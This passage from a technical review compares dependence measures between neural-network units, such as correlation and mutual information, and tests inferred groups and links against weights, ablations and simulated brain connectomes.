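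The 0.6% figure is also a poor measure of how often correlation fails. Mutual information was significant for 93% of all pairs, so the measures could rarely disagree about significance. The 193 pairs are at least 8% of the pairs without a significant correlation, which number fewer than 2,422. Chance could explain roughly half of the 193, since over 100 of 2,400 independent pairs would pass such a test. Answers on a short ordered scale also allow less room for curved relationships and extreme values than activations do.

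In brain research, *Comparative Analysis of Functional Connectivity Metrics in EEG Datasets* (2023) built networks from 19-electrode recordings and trained a classifier to identify people with epilepsy. The area under the ROC curve (50% is chance, 100% is perfect) was 94% with correlation and 95% with mutual information. The two measures were about equally useful for this task, but the networks they produced could still have had different edges.

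### When to expect agreement

Whether measures agree depends on the kind of relationship between the units. The table gives large-sample values for five pairs of units. In the third pair, the strengths are exponentially distributed.

| Pair | Pearson | Spearman | Distance correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
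| ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), with z normal | −0.47 | −0.86 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Always fire together, on 1% of samples, with unrelated strengths | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Independent, except that both reach 50 standard deviations on one sample in 500 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| x and x², with x uniform between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | Infinite |

For jointly normal pairs, the absolute values of all four measures in the table rise with the strength of the correlation. Ranking such pairs by absolute value therefore gives the same order for every measure, apart from sampling error. The rankings are also similar for pairs whose relationship always rises, without sharp bends or extreme values.

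The measures rank the five pairs differently. Pearson's r is highest for the pair with the shared extreme value, Spearman's coefficient and distance correlation are highest for the pair that always fires together, and mutual information is highest for the parabola. Pearson's r is the same for the normal pair and the sparse pair, although the normal pair has more than twice as much mutual information. The pair with the shared extreme value also shows that a high r does not guarantee that the other measures agree. In a language model with massive activations, switching from Pearson's r to a rank-based measure may completely change which pairs are strongest.

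### Testing agreement on one's own network

A researcher can check how much the choice of measure matters in a particular network:

1. Choose measures that can disagree, such as r, Spearman's coefficient, and binned mutual information with a separate bin for exact zeros. Compute them on the same activations. In a large layer, use a random sample of pairs, not those with the highest r.
2. Divide the texts or images into two halves and compute every measure in each half.
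3. Take the same number of top pairs for each measure, for example the top 1%, and find the share that two lists have in common. A common cut-off would not work, because the scales differ.
4. Compare the list for one measure in the first half with the list for the other measure in the second half. Then compare each measure with itself across the halves.
5. Plot the activations of pairs that only one measure ranks highly.
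6. Repeat the final analysis, such as clustering or pruning, with each measure and with randomly chosen units or pairs.

The fourth step separates real disagreement from sampling noise. Suppose the two halves of the data share 80% of their top 1% of pairs when ranked by r, and 60% when ranked by mutual information. If the top 1% by r in one half and the top 1% by mutual information in the other have 65% of their pairs in common, the measures select nearly the same pairs. If the overlap is 20%, they select mostly different pairs, though 20% is still far more than the 1% expected from unrelated rankings. Comparing both measures within one half would exaggerate their agreement, because the same sampling noise would affect both.

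The average difference over all pairs is less useful, because most values are close to zero. Balcells and colleagues found that using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million changed r by only 0.00019 on average. But with 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 had fired together ten times or fewer, so the average is weak evidence of how much r changed for the strong pairs. When two measures are used to sort units into groups, a researcher can compare the groupings using adjusted mutual information. When they are used to match units across networks, the researcher can calculate the share of units that keep the same best partner.

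The plots from the fifth step can suggest why two measures disagree, and a small change to the calculation can test each explanation. If taking the absolute value of r makes the measures agree, its sign caused the disagreement. If leaving out the most extreme thousandth of the samples makes them agree, a few large values caused it. For sparse units, the researcher can recompute both measures on the on/off states to test whether differences in activation strength were the cause. Pairs that still disagree may have a relationship that changes direction.

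Even complete agreement between measures doesn't identify the source of the dependence. In the earlier example, where mixing two classes of image made two units correlated, Spearman's coefficient, distance correlation and mutual information would also detect the dependence, given enough data.

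## Testing inferred structure against weights and interventions

Researchers can read every weight of an artificial network and alter any unit, so they can test whether groups or links inferred from dependence values match the network's connections and whether they affect its output.

### How weights and inputs produce a correlation

In a linear layer, the outputs are y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and each row of W holds one unit's weights. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. The weights are constants, so they can be moved outside the average:

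cov(y) = E[W(x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀWᵀ] = WΣWᵀ

A bias shifts only the mean, so it doesn't affect the covariance. The formula is exact for the pre-activations of any fully connected layer, because the nonlinear function comes afterwards.

Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of c, and two units have the weight rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The units' covariance is 0.6 + 0.8c, and their variances are 1 and 1 + 0.96c, so their correlation is

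r = (0.6 + 0.8c) / √(1 + 0.96c)

If the inputs are uncorrelated, r is 0.6. It falls to 0 when the input correlation is −0.75, and to −0.33 when it is −0.9. The same weights can therefore produce positive, zero or negative functional connectivity, depending on the data.

Different weights can also produce the same correlation. With uncorrelated inputs, the rows (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) also give an r of 0.6, although the first unit takes its input from x₂ instead of x₁. Rotating both rows by the same angle doesn't change WWᵀ, so output data alone can't identify the weights, however much there is.

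Recording the inputs as well removes this ambiguity. The covariance between pre-activations and inputs is WΣ, so a linear regression of each pre-activation on the inputs returns the unit's weights exactly if Σ is invertible. For post-ReLU values and jointly normal inputs, the regression returns the weights multiplied by the share of inputs on which the unit is active. Since the researcher already knows the weights, the regression is mainly useful for checking that the recording code has matched units and layers correctly.

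A researcher can also feed the first layer random inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlation between two pre-activations then equals the cosine similarity of their weight rows. Comparing this value with the correlation on real data shows how much of the dependence comes from the inputs.

### The 2021 clustering study

In 2021, Hod and colleagues tested whether groups of units found by clustering differ from arbitrary groups. They built two graphs for each of several image classifiers. In the weight graph, an edge's strength was the absolute weight between two units in adjacent layers, or, for channels, the sum of the absolute weights joining them. In the correlation graph, an edge's strength was the squared Spearman correlation between two units' activations over a set of validation images.

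They applied spectral clustering to each graph, once for the whole network and once layer by layer. The whole-network version used 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They split any cluster that spanned several layers into one group per layer, then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

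The first test, ablation, set all weights into and out of a group to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on test images not used to compute the correlations. The second, feature visualisation, used an optimisation procedure to create an image that maximised the sum of the group's absolute pre-activations. A high sum means that a single image can strongly affect the whole group, which suggests that its units respond to related features.

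Two statistics summarise the results. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln(percentile) over all groups, where a group's percentile is its rank among its random counterparts (low if the group scored higher than they did). Its expected value by chance is 0.98. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a group's score and μ is the mean score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference. The table gives the results for whole-network clustering.

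| Network and images | Graph | Ablation, Fisher | Ablation, effect | Visualisation, Fisher | Visualisation, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| | Correlations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| | Correlations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| VGG, small photographs | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
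| | Correlations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| | Correlations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| | Correlations | – | – | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
| | Correlations | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |

Across all the tests, including those of layer-by-layer clustering, the Fisher statistic was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 ablation tests and 15 of 20 visualisation tests. But the effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five of the ablation tests. The two can disagree because the Fisher statistic gives most weight to groups that were more important than all their random counterparts. If 40% of groups were, and the other 60% were less important than all of theirs, the statistic would still be 1.49. The clustering therefore found some unusually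 important groups, but the typical group was often no more important than a random one.

The groups generally did not specialise in particular classes. Hod and colleagues measured how unevenly each ablation affected the classes. Only the weight-based groups in the network for small photographs had a Fisher statistic significantly above chance. In VGG-16, the statistic was between 0.49 and 0.70, so removing a group usually affected the classes more evenly than removing random units did.

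Hod and colleagues saw no clear overall difference between the weight graph and the correlation graph, though the two differed much more in individual results. In ablation, the weight graph had the higher Fisher statistic in six of ten comparisons and the correlation graph in four. The weight graph did better in the fully connected network and VGG-16, but the correlation graph did better in the small convolutional network. For the network trained on small photographs, layer-by-layer clustering gave a visualisation score of 2.67 with correlations and 1.00 (about chance) with weights. The ImageNet results come from one trained network of each design, so the difference in VGG-16 may not be typical.

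The visualisation test may favour correlation-based groups because the grouping and the test both measure shared responses. Squared correlations group units that rise and fall together or in opposition, and the summed absolute pre-activations are high when one image pushes all of a group's units far from zero in either direction. Ablation is a more independent test because it measures an effect on the output.

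Unlike correlations, the weight graph's edges depend on the arbitrary scale of each ReLU neuron's weights. Hod and colleagues adjusted for batch normalisation but not for this scale. Multiplying each weight by the sending unit's standard deviation and dividing by that of the receiving unit's pre-activation would remove this dependence.

Deng and colleagues, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, in their small-world study, later ran intervention tests on language models. The 2021 study drew its random groups from the same layer, which the comparison of synergistic heads with random ones did not do, so depth cannot explain the 2021 results.

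### Recovering known wiring in simulated brains

Neuroscientists test inference methods on simulated circuits, where they know every connection. In the First Neural Connectomics Challenge, teams received simulated calcium-imaging signals, which follow neural activity through changes in fluorescence. Each main network had 1,000 neurons and about 15,000 connections, and its signals covered 179,500 time points. Teams had to rank all ordered pairs of neurons by how likely the first was to connect to the second.

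The organisers scored the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connected pair ranks above a randomly chosen unconnected one. A random ranking would score about 0.5. The winning team, Sutera, Joly and colleagues, also reported AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, in *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (2014). AUPRC reflects the share of top-ranked pairs that are connected, and a random ranking would score about 0.015 here. The table shows the team's results averaged over four networks.

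| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, raw signals | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Pearson correlation, filtered signals | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Generalised transfer entropy | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| GENIE3, a method based on decision trees | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Partial correlation, filtered signals | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Full winning method | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Filtering mattered more than the choice of measure. The filters smoothed the signal, kept only sharp rises, and gave less weight to moments when much of the network was active. Partial correlation did best with these filters, as expected of a measure that removes indirect links, but without them it did worse than filtered Pearson correlation. Its relative advantage was largest in a network with few connections per neuron, where a version averaged over several filter settings had an AUPRC of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for Pearson correlation. In a network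 with many connections, the values were 0.43 and 0.22.

The comparison comes from the winning team, which tuned its methods on one of the four networks. Sutera and colleagues say the full version clearly overfits the simulator and recommend the simpler one. They also had to limit the depth of the trees in GENIE3, which may have lowered its score. *Evaluation and Ensembling of Methods for Reverse Engineering of Brain Connectivity*, which used the challenge's simulator, found that combining methods improved both scores considerably.

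The AUROC of 0.93 overstates how accurately the connections were inferred. Magrans de Abril and colleagues warn that this can happen when one outcome is much more common than the other. About 984,000 of the 999,000 ordered pairs have no connection, so a cut-off that wrongly accepts only 5% of them adds 49,200 false connections, more than three times the number of real ones. Partial correlation also gives both directions of a pair the same score. In one of the networks, even a method that identified every connected pair, but not the direction, would have an AUPRC of only 0.79.

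Fitting a model of how neurons produce spikes can work better if the model suits the data. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* fitted a generalised linear model to spikes from 1,000 simulated neurons and recovered the connections with an error rate below 1% under ideal conditions. The error rate stayed low in several less ideal examples.

### Errors in strongly recurrent networks

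Recurrent connections can mislead an inference method even if it has unlimited data from every neuron. For example, suppose three neurons form a chain, A–B–C, with a weight v in both directions between neighbours and no connection between A and C. For each sample, the neurons receive independent external inputs of equal variance, and the network settles to x = Vx + s, where V holds the weights and s the inputs. Then x = (I − V)⁻¹s, so the covariance is again WΣWᵀ, with (I − V)⁻¹ in place of W.

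| Weight v | Correlation A–B | Correlation A–C | Partial correlation A–B | Partial correlation A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.78 | −0.26 |

With weak weights, both correlation and partial correlation show fairly well that A and C are not connected. With strong weights, the correlation between A and C is almost as high as between connected neighbours. Partial correlation reduces the error but still indicates a negative link, because A and C both send input to B, and conditioning on B makes them dependent. The error comes from using the wrong model rather than from a lack of data, since a researcher who knew how this network worked could recover V exactly by taking the matrix square root of the precision matrix.

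Das and Fiete, in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, found this kind of bias in sophisticated inference methods, which tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but unconnected. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they simulated a ring of neurons with the same pattern of connections at weak, medium and strong weights. Strong weights let the network generate its own activity patterns, and the methods then inferred false connections. Das and Fiete suggest that injecting strong noise, or pushing the network far from its usual state, may reduce the bias.

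Other simulations point to the same difficulty. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) added a few neurons that strongly drove the rest, which made much of the network fire together. The estimates then did not reflect the true connections, even the weak ones. The paper concludes that accurate inference requires diverse activity patterns. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found systematic errors in common methods that separate a neuron's response to stimuli from the influence of other neurons. Choosing which influences to include before estimating their size reduced these errors.

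Precise timing can help to separate direct from indirect connections. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derived a counterpart of WΣWᵀ for a wide range of nonlinear recurrent networks. At each frequency ω, the covariance of the neurons' activity is

C(ω) = GΛG†, with G = (I − V)⁻¹ = I + V + V² + …

Here V contains the weights, adjusted for each synapse's time course and the receiving neuron's sensitivity. Λ is a diagonal matrix of effective noise, and † denotes the conjugate transpose. The term V represents direct connections, V² paths through one other neuron, and so on. Each step smooths the signal, so direct connections dominate the fastest fluctuations.

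Wakhloo and Mizera used this to reconstruct connections in a simulated network of 1,000 spiking neurons from 5.6 hours of activity in 200 of them. The method does not require recording the whole network, but it assumes stationary, asynchronous activity. This excludes strong collective dynamics, which are common in the networks where inference is hardest.

Tests on real circuits require both activity and wiring data from the same neurons. Shakiba and colleagues used mouse data that include both for nearly 12,000 neurons, with activity measured by calcium imaging and wiring by electron microscopy, but they did not test whether the wiring can be inferred from the activity.

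### Which lessons apply to feedforward networks

A feedforward network has no loops, so activity cannot circulate and amplify itself, and the series for G ends at Vᴸ⁻¹ in a network with L layers of units. Correlated inputs can still produce strong correlations between unconnected units, as WΣWᵀ shows, and conditioning on later units can create false links. Using more varied inputs or adding noise to a layer's inputs can help reveal how the weights contribute, but the resulting correlations no longer describe the network's normal activity.

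Like Granger causality, the high-frequency method needs a time axis, so it does not apply to an image classifier. The success of partial correlation in the challenge does not transfer directly either, because only 1.5% of the ordered pairs there had a connection, whereas every unit in a fully connected layer has a weight to every unit in the next. A suitable test is whether pairs with stronger dependence also have larger weights, after adjusting the weights for the units' standard deviations. If pruning has removed most of the weights, AUPRC becomes useful again.

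The lesson about preprocessing does apply to artificial units, where the equivalent choices include whether to record values before or after the ReLU, how to summarise a channel's map, and whether to exclude extreme activations. A researcher can use the known weights to compare these choices before relying on a more elaborate measure.

### How redundancy hides the effect of ablation

Removing one unit may leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged even if the unit's function is essential. Suppose two identical units output 1 for images of dogs and 0 otherwise, and the classifier answers "dog" if twice their sum, minus 1, is positive. For a dog, the total is 3. Removing either unit lowers it to 1, and the answer stays the same. Removing both lowers it to −1, and the classifier misses every dog. The loss or the output value before the decision is a more sensitive measure than accuracy because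 it can change even when the answer does not.

A backup unit can hide another unit's effect on the output when only one of them is removed. Let unit A output a non-negative value x, and let a later unit B compute ReLU(x − A), receiving x through a connection that skips A's layer. The network's output is A + B. Normally A equals x, so B is zero. If A is removed, B becomes x and the output does not change. Removing B alone has no effect either, but removing both reduces the output to zero. B is always zero in recordings of the intact network, so grouping units by any dependence measure on those recordings would not place B with A.

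Redundancy can also make a group look more important than random groups. Suppose a layer of 64 units contains four copies of a unit, and any one copy is enough for the network to work. If clustering puts all four in a group of eight, removing that group causes a large drop in accuracy. A random group of eight contains all four only about once in 9,000 draws, so removing the cluster will almost certainly reduce accuracy more than removing any of the 19 random groups. The effect is real, but it is evidence of duplication rather than a division of labour between different units.

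Hod and colleagues argued that redundancy was not the only cause of their results, since the correlation graph should detect duplicates more readily than the weight graph but did not reliably find more important groups. This argument is limited because duplicates often have similar weights too, so both graphs would tend to group them. Hod and colleagues also trained networks without regularisation, which should contain less redundancy. However, the published ablation and visualisation tables contain identical numbers for these networks, probably because of a copying error, so they do not settle the question.

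To check for duplicates, a researcher can remove all but one member of a group, keeping a different member each time. If any single member preserves most of the network's performance, the group is largely redundant. If the network needs several members at once, they probably contribute different information.

### A procedure for testing a group or link

1. Divide the inputs into two parts, keeping each document or image in one part. Use the first to choose the measure, the threshold and the groups, and reserve the second for testing.
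2. Recompute the dependence values on the second part. Compare each group's average with those of random groups of the same size from the same layer. A higher average supports a claim about functional connectivity on that kind of input.
3. Compare the weights. For units in adjacent layers, test whether the adjusted weights joining them are larger than those joining random pairs. This supports a claim about structural connectivity. Units in the same layer usually have no weights between them, so similar incoming or outgoing weights show only that they have similar sources or targets.
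4. Remove the group and measure the change in loss on the second part. Replace each unit with its mean as well as with zero, because setting a unit that is always near 5 to zero shifts the next layer's input even if the unit carries little information.
5. Use enough random groups. With 19, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Testing 16 groups with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 319 random groups for each. Matching them on average activation and variance also helps to rule out the possibility that the chosen units matter only because they are more active.
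6. Remove single members, pairs, the whole group, and all members but one, to find redundancy that a single ablation would miss.
7. To test a link from one unit to another, change the first over the range of values it normally takes and record the second. A change in the second shows causal influence between them. A change in loss after removing a group shows only that the group influences the output, not that its members influence each other.
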